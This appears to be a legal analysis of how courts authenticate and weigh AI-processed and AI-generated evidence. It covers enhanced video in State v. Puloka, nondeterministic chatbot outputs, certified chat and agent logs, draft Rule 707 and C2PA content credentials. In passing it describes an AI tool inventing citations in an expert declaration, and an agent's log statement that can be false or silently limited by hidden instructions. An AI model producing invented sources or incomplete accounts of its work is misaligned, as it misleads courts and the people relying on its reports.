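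When a detector finds no sign of fabrication, the result deserves particular caution if it comes from a party with something to gain. If the detector misses 5 per cent of fakes and its errors on different versions are independent, someone who makes 20 versions has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and can then submit that one.

### Better proof than a score

The injured driver's lawyer should first seek the original recording by asking the motorist for the camera and its memory card, because a copy sent through a messaging app has usually lost metadata and picture quality. An examiner can then compare the clip with the files recorded before and after it. Many dashboard cameras save short files in sequence, so a fabricated clip would need names, times and traffic consistent with those files.

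Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article is in the committee's papers, considers examining the source device the most dependable way to resolve a serious dispute. A phone's operating system records when a file appeared and which app created it. If a threatening message exists only as a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, it is probably fabricated. That check might have helped a Florida woman who, according to Heaton and colleagues, spent two days in jail after her former partner allegedly faked text messages from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

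Examining the device can miss a fake that someone displayed on a monitor and filmed, because the camera will have stored a new and apparently genuine file. A camera that signs its recordings would sign that file too.

Separate recordings of an event help answer a claim of fabrication, because a fabricator would have to make them all agree. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) describes *R v Medow*, an Ontario case in which an officer's body camera and car camera both recorded an encounter at a traffic stop. The judge acknowledged that deepfakes were widespread but rejected the unsupported claim that the police had manipulated the footage. Two police cameras are less independent of each other than a police camera and a shop's camera. For the red-light clip, the best corroboration would be footage from a bus or a nearby business, or the city's log of when the lights changed.

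Witnesses come last in this order, although their value varies greatly. The motorist who saw the car pass the red light can describe it under oath and face cross-examination, and her account would be evidence even without the clip. A friend who only recognises the car in the clip adds little, because a fabricator would have copied the right car. Sometimes a witness is almost the only evidence, as in *Amyda*, and the other side should then be able to test how she got the recording and who else had pictures of what it shows.

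Few litigants can pay for all of this, and many disputes don't justify it. A judge can begin by ordering the party who holds the record to produce the original, which costs little. If that party has only a copy, the judge should ask why.

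## Which assumptions fail when a model produces the record

Suppose the motorist hands over her memory card, and an examiner confirms that the red-light clip is genuine. The car's number plate is too blurred to read, so the injured driver's expert runs the clip through an AI enhancement tool, which produces a sharp plate. Nobody has fabricated anything, but some of the characters may be based more on the tool's training images than on what the camera recorded.

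A trained model can either process a real measurement, as the enhancement tool did, or generate a record from a prompt, as a chatbot does when someone asks it how fast a car was going. A processed measurement usually has an original that the other side can examine, but a generated record may be based on nothing except the prompt and the model.

### Measurements that a model has processed

Many ordinary sensor records now pass through a model. A phone merges several exposures and uses trained software to reduce noise before it saves a photograph. A gunshot-detection system locates a bang by comparing when the sound reached different microphones, and a classifier then labels it as a gunshot or a firework. Transcription software turns a recorded interview into text. A driver-assistance system labels shapes in its camera images as cars or pedestrians.

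The party offering such a record should keep the signal that went into the model. If the recording of an interview survives, anyone can check a disputed sentence of the transcript by listening. Photographs are harder to check, because most phones discard the separate exposures and keep only the processed picture. This seldom matters for deciding whether a car was at the junction, but it may matter for deciding what a distant sign said.

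Sometimes a party needs to prove only what the model's output was. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used the annotated video to argue that the car had failed to warn its driver of what it had detected. For that argument, the software only had to log its own detections correctly. Someone who used the same video to prove that a pedestrian was 116 feet ahead would also have to show how often the software misidentifies other objects as people and how accurately it estimates distance.

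### Enhanced video: *State v. Puloka*

The best-known ruling on AI enhancement came in 2024, when Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded an enhanced video from a Washington State murder case. The state had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting, which a bystander filmed on a phone. The original video, about ten seconds long, was already in evidence when the defence offered a second version that its expert had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) describes the ruling as an apparent landmark.

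Washington applies the *Frye* test, which requires a novel scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. McCullogh held that this community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that the analysts had not peer-reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the defence expert did not know which videos the developer had trained the model on, or whether it used generative AI. The state's expert testified that the program had altered shapes and colours and multiplied the number of pixels by about 16.

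The factor of 16 is the weakest of these points, because conventional enlargement to the same size would add just as many pixels. The important difference is how the new pixels get their values. Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that standard methods calculate each new pixel from the recorded ones by a known formula. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 40 and 80, linear interpolation gives a new pixel halfway between them a value of 60, and any examiner can check the calculation. A generative tool may instead put a hard edge there, because similar patterns in its training images usually marked edges. The camera did not record that edge, although it may be in the right place.

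A restored image can become less trustworthy as it becomes more convincing. Resch describes a 2024 proof that the minimum uncertainty about the true scene rises as restored images become more realistic. A tool whose images look perfectly realistic has at least twice the uncertainty that the restoration task itself imposes.

McCullogh also found that the enhanced video failed Washington's versions of Rules 702 and 403. He wrote that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and he feared a trial within a trial about those methods. A jury convicted Puloka in May 2024. When Resch wrote, no appeals court had reversed the ruling, and no published US decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. But *Puloka* is one trial judge's decision, and the defence had offered little evidence to support the video. Another judge would have much more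 to consider if the tool's developer had published its training data and error rates.

Resch also argues from the originals rule. Rule 1003 generally admits a duplicate as freely as the original, but Rule 1001(e) requires a duplicate to reproduce the original accurately. Generative enhancement adds and removes detail, so the proponent must justify the result another way, most naturally as expert evidence. The opponent should make clear that the objection does not extend to the original recording.

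A better way for the injured driver to use her blurred number plate is to have her expert film plates with known characters through the same camera, at the same distance and in similar light, and show the jury which ones produce the blur in the original. If an 8 and a B fit equally well, the jury will learn that, whereas the enhanced plate would show only one of them.

### A flag and the data behind it: *Loma Deli*

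When a model's output points to ordinary records, a party can sometimes rely on the records alone. Judge Cronan (2021), in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. et al v. United States of America*, upheld the Department of Agriculture's decision to bar a Bronx shop from the federal food-benefits programme. The department had concluded that the shop was trafficking in benefits, for example by exchanging them for cash.

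The department's ALERT system had flagged patterns in the shop's card transactions. A contractor then visited the shop, and officials examined 6,119 transactions from six months and judged 328 of them suspicious. One household had spent $119.50 there 21 minutes after spending $31.69 at a nearby superstore. The owner argued that ALERT's patterns were inadmissible without an expert or evidence that the system produced an accurate result. Cronan answered that ALERT had only started the investigation. The department had based its decision on the visit, comparisons with other shops, customers' shopping habits and the transaction data, whose accuracy the owner did not dispute.

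*Loma Deli* is easy to overread, because Cronan did not decide what proof ALERT's output would need. He did not rely on that output, and for much the same reason he refused to let the owner question officials about how the system worked. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* nevertheless cites the case as suggesting that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, though not the underlying data.

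The ruling also makes the line between data and output look clearer than it is. A card terminal can record a purchase of $31.99, but calling that purchase excessive requires choosing a threshold. The Counter's *How an algorithm kicks small businesses out of the food stamps program* reports that a department analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade testified in 2017 that he had no idea who originally set its parameters. The exact threshold mattered less for Loma Deli, because its benefit sales were about twice the average for convenience stores in the county. The shop also bore the burden of proof, so the ruling gives little help to a party that must prove its case with a score.

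### Seven assumptions behind device evidence

Seven assumptions support the use of a crash recorder's speed log in court. Most can hold for a processed measurement if someone has kept the right records, but fewer hold for a record generated from a prompt.

| Assumption | Model processes a measurement | Model generates a record from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| There is a defined correct answer | Usually: the bang was a gunshot or it was not | For some factual questions; not for an assessment or a free summary |
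| The process is fixed | Yes, for one version with the same settings | Only if the version, hidden instructions and retrieved documents all stay the same |
| The result is repeatable | Often, if the software controls its random numbers | Not by default on most hosted services |
| Someone has measured the error rate in similar conditions | Possible, but often missing | Rare, because a new prompt can be a new task |
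| A witness can explain the process | The design and tests, but seldom the individual result | The same, and the provider may have no part in the case |
| The party who asked did not influence the result | Yes, if the system ran automatically before the dispute | No, if that party wrote the prompt |
| The version is still available for testing | Yes, if someone preserved the software | Only while the provider keeps it, unless the model can run elsewhere |

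The absence of a correct answer is the hardest problem to repair, because nobody can measure errors without one. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware rejected a damages expert's use of two patent-rating tools. According to an article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the expert could not explain how one tool calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the other, which its vendor advertised as AI-powered, but gave its inputs equal weight without connecting them to a patent's value. Even a full explanation of the first score would not have let anyone check its accuracy, because a patent has no independently measured "impact" to compare it with.

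Where there is a correct answer, the error rate becomes central. Image examiners should expect lawyers to ask for it, according to SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025). The error rate is one of the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) that guide federal judges in applying Rule 702, along with testing, peer review, operating standards and general acceptance. None of these factors is essential.

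An error rate helps a court only if the tests resembled the case. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) cites work by Cuellar and colleagues on facial recognition in poor-quality police images. When photographs were degraded, leading programs misidentified darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people. A single error rate from clear passport photographs would not reveal that difference. A chatbot's score on a law exam is even less useful for judging whether it estimated a car's speed correctly.

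The inability to explain a model is a less decisive objection than it seems, because crash analysts generally cannot explain their devices either, as the Justice Department pointed out. But somebody can explain how a crash module turns wheel pulses into a stored speed, whereas even the engineers who built a large model usually cannot trace why it gave one answer and not another. Xavier Rodriguez and Richard Lapp, in an article quoted in the committee's papers, suggest calling software engineers, the vendor's employees or data scientists. These witnesses can describe how the model was trained and tested, which may be enough if the tests were good.

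The committee's papers also quote a proposal for an "explainable-enough" standard, which would accept an audit trail that makes the method as reproducible as technical limits allow. An audit trail helps an opponent find mistakes in how someone used a tool, but a perfectly documented run can still produce a wrong answer. The party offering the evidence would also need to show the tool's error rate.

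A newer problem is that an interested party can influence the record. A crash module stores a vehicle's speed before any dispute begins, while a party who uses a model often runs it afterwards and chooses the settings, the wording and which result to disclose. The wording can affect the output even when the input is a real image. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) describes a system that combines a degraded face image with written instructions, including "sharp facial features" and "maintain original facial structure". The second instruction does not guarantee that the structure stays the same, and an investigator who added a suspect's features to the prompt might change the resulting face. Resch therefore advises defence lawyers to ask what the settings were, whether there were other attempts, and why the prosecution chose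 the result it offers.

### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court tested whether Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, gave repeatable results. An expert had used Copilot to check his calculation of damages in a dispute over a trust, but he could not recall his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The court entered one prompt repeatedly and got a different value each time. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and received a recommendation that experts verify them. The varying values are much better evidence about Copilot's reliability than this reply, which is weak evidence because it is another AI output.

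Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one partly at random. Forensic Focus' *Unscrambling Pixels* explains that software can repeat the random choices by starting from the same number, called a seed. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the random choices, because the software always picks the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

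In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reports the results of giving a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two runs picked at random therefore had less than an 8 per cent chance of matching word for word.

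All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of the city, but a model calculates each token from the ones before it, so a harmless difference in wording can eventually lead to different content.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

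A model's output can change with how busy the server is. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of this batch changes the order in which numbers are added. The resulting tiny rounding differences can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. A common explanation had been that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the researchers showed that this was not the main cause, since repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results. The user cannot see or control the batch size, and an ordinary chat log would not record it.

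The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting three types of calculation so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the system ran slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, another program for running models.

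An opponent who reruns a prompt and gets different words has not shown that the original log is false, because wording normally varies between runs on an ordinary service. Nor do identical words show that an answer is true. If the model had given the wrong birthplace, the repaired software could have repeated the mistake 1,000 times. The fix also doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware or software versions, so an expert who wants an exact repeat must record which hardware and software versions were used.

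### Random variation, new versions and learning

Running a prompt many times on one day measures random variation but cannot show what an earlier version of the system would have produced. If a chatbot gave one answer in March and another in October, the provider may have replaced the model in between, and 1,000 runs in October would not establish what the March version usually said.

Most deployed language models do not learn continuously from their users, though people often claim they do. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and these normally stay the same while it answers questions. The provider may use stored conversations to train a later version. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because software saved notes and added them to the new prompt. Some other systems, such as fraud detectors, retrain frequently,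 so a lawyer should ask how often the parameters change.

Even if a model's parameters stay fixed, the provider can change the system around it by rewriting the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, altering a filter or connecting a new search tool. A product name such as "Copilot" doesn't identify the version or configuration that produced a record, so a request for disclosure should cover the exact model version, the settings, the hidden instructions, any saved notes and any documents the system retrieved.

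The request should also ask the provider to preserve the model version. More than six years passed between the crash in *Benavides* and the verdict, and a provider may retire a hosted model much sooner. If the model's parameters can be downloaded, a party can store and hash them along with the software that runs them. Otherwise the opponent depends on the provider to keep the old version and, unless the run can be verified technically, to be truthful about which version it used.

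### What a certified chat or agent log proves

Suppose that on the evening of the crash somebody used the first driver's account to ask a chatbot how to erase a car's crash recorder. The provider produces the conversation with a written certification. If the certification is detailed enough, it can show that the account sent the question at 21:14 and that the system returned a particular reply. The injured driver needs other evidence, such as records from the first driver's phone, to prove who typed the question. If he wrote it, Rule 801(d)(2) removes the hearsay objection when she offers it against him. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot's advice was correct, because she is using the question to show what he wanted to do.

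Now suppose he uploads photographs of the damage and asks how fast he was going, and the chatbot answers 44 miles per hour. The same kind of certification can prove that the chatbot gave this answer, but not that the answer is correct. Rule 902(13) makes the two easy to confuse because it refers to a process that "produces an accurate result" without specifying which process. An engineer can honestly certify that the provider's software stores replies accurately, and a lawyer may then present the reply as accurate. The engineer should state in the certificate that it covers the logging and not the speed estimate.

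A business-records certification under Rule 902(11) can cover an AI provider's records of accounts, times and usage, which the provider has business reasons to keep accurate. It does not establish that each reply is true, because the provider does not rely on the truth of each reply to run its business. The certification of Facebook's records in *Browne* had a similar limit.

The entries in an agent's log need to be considered separately because they come from different sources. An agent is a model that can operate other software, for example to search a database or send an email. Its log may contain the user's instructions, the model's text, commands to other programs and those programs' responses. Suppose a garage's agent writes, "I checked the recall database and found no recalls for this module." That sentence is an AI output, and it can be false even if the log is authentic. A logged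 command is better evidence that the agent sent a query, and a logged response is better evidence of what came back. The database operator's own record is better still, because the garage does not control it.

A log can also mislead by omission. If the garage's hidden instructions were to ignore recalls more than five years old, the agent's statement that it found none would cover only the past five years. A matching hash would not reveal that the instructions were missing from the log. Under Rule 106, the opponent can require the proponent to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time.

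### The case for a frozen model

A developer can test a frozen model, one whose version and settings no longer change, more thoroughly than anyone has tested some of the instruments that courts accept. Singh and Devi note that a validated algorithm applies the same criteria to every case, which may reduce the effects of human bias and fatigue. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* argues that AI may be acceptable in some forensic contexts with tight limits and safeguards.

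A model can be tested far more extensively than the devices in these cases were. Suppose a laboratory tests a frozen gunshot classifier on 10,000 recordings of known origin, and it mislabels 200. Its error rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. The customer in *Gafford* had sent her tracker on one test delivery before setting her trap, and the crash analyst made six test drives. A device that failed 39 per cent of the time would still pass six independent tests in a row about one time in 20.

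That comparison slightly understates the case for the simpler device, because an engineer who knows how a crash module calculates speed can explain why a module that is right at 60 and 70 miles per hour should also be right at 65. Usually no one can give a similar explanation of how a classifier will handle recordings that differ from those in its test. It might do well on 10,000 recordings from open streets and badly in a courtyard with echoes, so the 2 per cent figure applies only to recordings like those in the test.

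The argument is still sound for a narrow task with known answers, including one done by a language model. If a laboratory fixes the model's version, settings and prompt, and uses it only to find dates in repair invoices, the laboratory can count its mistakes. A court should not accept the chatbot's "44 miles per hour" just because the model does well on unrelated tests. It would have much better reason to accept an estimate from a model fixed in the same way if someone had compared that model's estimates from photographs of 5,000 other crashes with the speeds on the cars' recorders, and could give the typical error for crashes like this one.

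## Proposed evidence rules for AI output

Under the current federal rules, how closely a judge examines the chatbot's estimate of 44 miles per hour depends largely on who presents it. If the first driver hires a crash analyst who adopts the figure, the driver must show under Rule 702 that the method behind it is more likely than not reliable. If he instead testifies to what the chatbot answered, no rule clearly requires that proof. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, but he can reply that he is not giving his own opinion. He might also get the answer admitted through a written certification under Rule 902(13). The judge could still exclude it under Rule 403 as misleading, but that rule favours admission and contains no test of reliability.

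Furman says draft Rule 707 is meant to fill this gap. His example is a facial-recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Courts have managed reasonably well when an expert is involved. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer concluded that a tool for splitting firewood had a defective design, then asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The judge let him testify because he had reached his conclusion through his own analysis and decades of experience. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court excluded an expert's declaration that contained citations an AI tool had invented.

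### Two versions of Rule 707

The judiciary published the first text in August 2025. The rules committee rewrote it in May 2026 after reading the public's comments.

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | A "product of artificial intelligence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it |
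| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts open to judicial notice |
| What the proponent must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out in full |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a requirement | Ordinarily required; other proof "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice | Only in the committee note | Reasonable notice, so that the opponent can respond |
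| Definition | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people |

Both versions apply only to output that would require expert testimony if it came from a person. Several commenters overlooked this condition and complained that the August text would cover every email. An email is machine-generated, but nobody needs expertise to say what it contains.

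The redraft's definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and it is too broad. Read literally, it covers an airbag controller, which decides whether to fire the airbag for a purpose its engineers set and, in many cars, also stores the speed log. The committee note refers judges to a narrower description elsewhere in the Act, but lawyers could still argue at length about what the definition covers. A better definition would depend on whether a developer had trained the system on examples, although that would leave out programs with hand-written rules, such as some fraud detectors.

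The expert requirement also may not bring an expert to trial. The committee considered a version that would have required an expert at trial, where the opponent could cross-examine, but its members preferred the version in the table, under which the proponent must "provide" an expert to explain the system. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, assumed that it chose "provide" deliberately and that the expert would not always have to testify. The judge might then accept an affidavit, and the jury would see only the output. The committee could fix this by requiring the expert to appear at trial whenever the opponent asks in advance.

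The draft note advises judges to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The proponent can overcome this objection by having an expert describe the training and show a low error rate. Engineers usually can't trace why a large model gave a particular answer, so admissibility would often depend on this exception.

Scholars quoted in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules disagree about whether testing can replace explanation. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think it can. They borrow an example from a well-known AI textbook, a choice between flying in an untested aircraft with a detailed safety argument and flying in one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no guaranteed explanation. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a court must be able to follow the method. They describe an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses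 but had learned to spot a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures.

That classifier would have passed any test using pictures from the same collection, which is a good reason to distrust a developer's own tests. But independent testers with new photographs would have caught the fault without explaining the model. The draft note encourages such testing because it includes the questions of whether outsiders have evaluated the system and whether the opponent can get access to it.

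### An AirTag, a face match and a repair estimate

In *Gafford*, a postal customer with no technical knowledge testified about the location of her AirTag. Capra, the committee's drafter, cited the case to show what happens without Rule 702's standards. Even the August text might not have covered it. An AirTag is hardly the kind of simple scientific instrument that the text exempts, but Capra also says that the rule does not reach routine data. If the text did apply, one test delivery would probably not have been enough, and the prosecutor would have needed an engineer or more tests. The May text applies only to AI, so Capra's own example would almost certainly fall under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9).

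Both versions clearly cover a face-recognition match that a police officer presents without an expert. Suppose the police compare a still from a shop's camera with a million licence photographs, and the program wrongly matches one pair of different people in every 100,000. The search will produce about ten false matches even if the offender's photograph is not in the database. An officer who knows only that the program is "99.999 per cent accurate" could mislead a jury. The prosecution could have tried to prove reliability with published studies alone under the August text, but under the redraft it would ordinarily need an expert, who could explain why the size of the database matters.

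Neither version would prevent a wrongful arrest. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and detention in St. Louis after a false match. The police had searched a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. A federal judge let his claim about the lack of training proceed. Capra treats the case as an example of the problem Rule 707 addresses, but Rule 1101 exempts arrest warrants and bail decisions from most of the evidence rules, so Rule 707 would do little for someone whom the police detain on a false match and later release.

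Suppose an insurer's program looks at photographs of the second driver's car and estimates that repairs will cost $8,400. If a claims handler presents the printout without knowing how the program works, both versions apply, because a human estimator would normally testify as an expert. Part of the estimate may be simple arithmetic, such as 30 hours of labour at $90 an hour. Nobody needs an expert to check the $2,700 total, but the insurer would have to show that the program's figure of 30 hours is reliable.

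The result can change when the evidence is offered for a different purpose. If the driver sues the insurer for ignoring its own estimate, she needs to prove only that the insurer had the figure. Neither version should apply, because her case doesn't depend on whether $8,400 was correct.

### Support and opposition

The committee counted 59 written comments on the August text in its papers. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters. Its main reason, given in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, was that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standards. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

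The law firm Proskauer reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the rule. At the May 2026 meeting, its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the department would rather have no Rule 707. She argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611. That rule lets a judge control how parties present evidence, but it is a weak basis for excluding an unreliable result. Proskauer adds that the department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. If that were right, Rule 707 would add little to the department's burden.

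Nicole Owens, speaking for the federal defenders, said they were already seeing AI output offered without experts. She accepted that a simple copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if investigators feed the copy into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships, she said, the tool is doing an expert's work. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

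The published decisions give the department some support. Capra's spring 2026 memorandum added *Gafford*, *Gatlin* and *Gogic* as recent developments. *Gafford* concerned a tracker, *Gatlin* had not reached trial, and the judge in *Gogic* refused to admit the disputed spreadsheets without more proof. No court in these cases admitted an AI conclusion at trial without an expert. But most federal defendants plead guilty, so a questionable match can influence a case without any judge ruling on it. The defenders' experience is therefore better evidence than the few opinions, though it does not show how common the problem is.

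The New York City Bar suggested putting the new requirements into the discovery rules, Civil Rule 26 and Criminal Rule 16. An opponent needs information about a system before challenging it, but disclosure alone would leave the judge without a clear standard for excluding unreliable output.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the August text would make it harder to admit location data and surveillance footage. The redraft removes most of that risk. Some cameras use trained software to reduce noise, so their pictures are arguably AI output, but a witness can usually describe what a picture shows without being an expert.

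Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, objected that the August text was too permissive. It wanted a presumption that "machine opinions" are admissible only through an expert, and pointed out that a warning in a committee note cannot control the text of a rule. The redraft incorporates much of this. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ still questions whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

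Other critics worried about the cost to litigants who cannot afford experts. The objection was serious when the rule might have covered an AirTag, because its owner had no other way to track her mail. It is less serious for a program's repair estimate, because a party who can't afford to validate the program can ask a garage for a quotation. A rule limited to AI is therefore easier to justify than the August text, if the committee can write a workable definition.

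### Bellin's alternative: treat AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, which would make them inadmissible unless an exception applied. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. Bellin observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the offender. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it.

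The rules committee objected to applying the hearsay rule to AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is less convincing for a chatbot's accusation than for a speed log. The hearsay rule covers a dead witness's statements even though that witness can't be cross-examined.

Under Bellin's approach, the judge could exclude the officer's testimony without a hearing on how the model works, because no ordinary exception covers a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime. The repair estimate would be harder to rule on. The business-records exception in Rule 803(6) covers opinions as well as facts, and an insurer might argue that it routinely stores and relies on the program's estimates. If a court adapted the exception to AI in that way, the driver would have to show that the estimate was untrustworthy, even though the insurer controls the program. Under Rule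 707, the insurer would have to prove that the estimate was reliable.

Rule 807, the residual exception, would be a better model. It requires the proponent to show that a statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which a judge could assess from validation tests. But a rule modeled on it would still have to define AI, which is also a problem for Rule 707. It would be most useful for casual answers from chatbots, while forensic programs need the fuller examination that Rule 707 would require.

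### The federal timetable and state law

The public could comment on the August text until 16 February 2026. The advisory committee revised the rule on 7 May but did not ask to publish the new version. In early June the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, left Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes for further study. The advisory committee held a symposium on both drafts on 15 October.

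Law360 reported a drift towards shelving the AI project and cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The evidence amendments now open for public comment do not include Rule 707.

Even if the committee revives the rule, it will take years to come into force. A new version needs public comment, then approval by both committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress can still block it. According to the minutes of the May meeting, a rule published in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. Publication in summer 2027 would make the earliest date 1 December 2029. That is consistent with Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), which estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

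The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to Bellin's abstract. Louisiana's duty to verify evidence covers false or manipulated items, but a genuine AI estimate can be wrong without being either. State judges have instead relied on their existing tests for scientific evidence. In *Puloka*, the court asked whether forensic analysts generally accepted the enhancement tool. In *Weber*, the New York court said that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should apply a similar test before admitting it. Both are trial-level rulings, so other courts may decide differently. In Canada, Wilbur reported on 3 November that the text of Ontario's proposed rules was due that month.

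### What to prepare without a special rule

The note to the May 2026 redraft has no legal force, but it is a useful guide to what a careful judge may ask. Proskauer expects Rule 702's principles to shape any final rule, so preparation along these lines is unlikely to be wasted. For a face-recognition match, the proponent should prepare the following:

| Question in the draft note | What to have ready |
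|---|---|
| Did the training data represent the people concerned? | Details of the training photographs, and error rates by age, sex and skin tone |
| Has anyone tested the system in similar conditions? | Results for poor-quality camera stills and a database of similar size |
| What records exist, and can someone reproduce the result? | The original image, software version, settings, full list of candidates and log of every search |
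| Have independent testers examined the system? | Their reports, and a licence or supervised access for the opponent's expert |
| Has the opponent received enough information? | A written account of how the program compares faces, its known limits and any human review |

The proponent should collect the records while running the system, because they may be impossible to recover later, like the forgotten prompt in *Weber*. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on the August text, suggested asking for records that identify the model version and reveal missing or altered inputs. A hash of each input and output would help with the second request. The proponent should also keep unsuccessful and contradictory runs.

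A party who needs the output to be correct should hire an expert now, even though no special rule requires one. The expert must be able to defend the tests, not just operate the program.

Both sides should raise AI evidence early. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* recommends discussing its reliability, authentication and disclosure at the parties' planning conference under Civil Rule 26(f) and the judge's conference under Rule 16. The article covers the Eastern District of Virginia, where the Alexandria judges do not plan to issue standing orders on AI, but the advice applies elsewhere. Paul Grimm, the former judge who decided *Lorraine*, and Maura Grossman told the committee that early disclosure and discovery could avoid the need for a full reliability hearing in every case. If the judge admits the output, the opponent can ask the judge to give jurors the draft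 note's warning about machine error.

The proponent should also look for evidence of the same fact that doesn't depend on the model. A face match can lead detectives to a suspect's phone records or to a witness who knows him, and a mechanic can inspect a damaged car. If that evidence is good enough, the proponent may not need to offer the AI output.

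## Content credentials and watermarks, and how they have held up

The records needed to defend an AI output are easy to lose, because somebody has to save them when the output is made. Content provenance schemes automate part of this. A device or program attaches a signed history to each file it creates, or hides a signal in the picture or sound itself.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the leading format for signed histories of digital content. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. The term does not cover whether the content is true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with the format, Leica's M11-P, to October 2023. Nikon, Sony, Canon and Google have since added it to cameras or phones.

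Suppose two more pictures turn up in the junction case. A pedestrian photographed the crash with a phone that adds content credentials to its photos, and her picture shows the first driver's light at red. The first driver offers a picture he made with an AI image generator, in which the light is green.

### How a phone and an AI generator sign a picture

The software that assembles a C2PA manifest is called a claim generator. In the pedestrian's phone, it works in five steps:

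1. It writes assertions, which are statements such as "a camera captured this image", often with a time and a location.
2. It hashes the image file, leaving out any stretches of data that the specification allows it to exclude, and puts the hash in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches the matching signing certificate.
4. It may ask an independent service for a trusted timestamp on the signature.
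5. It embeds the manifest in the image file.

The fourth step needs an internet connection. According to *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, by the security researcher Buchanan (2026), Google's Pixel 10 avoids this requirement by relying on the phone's own clock, so the recorded time is only as trustworthy as the phone.

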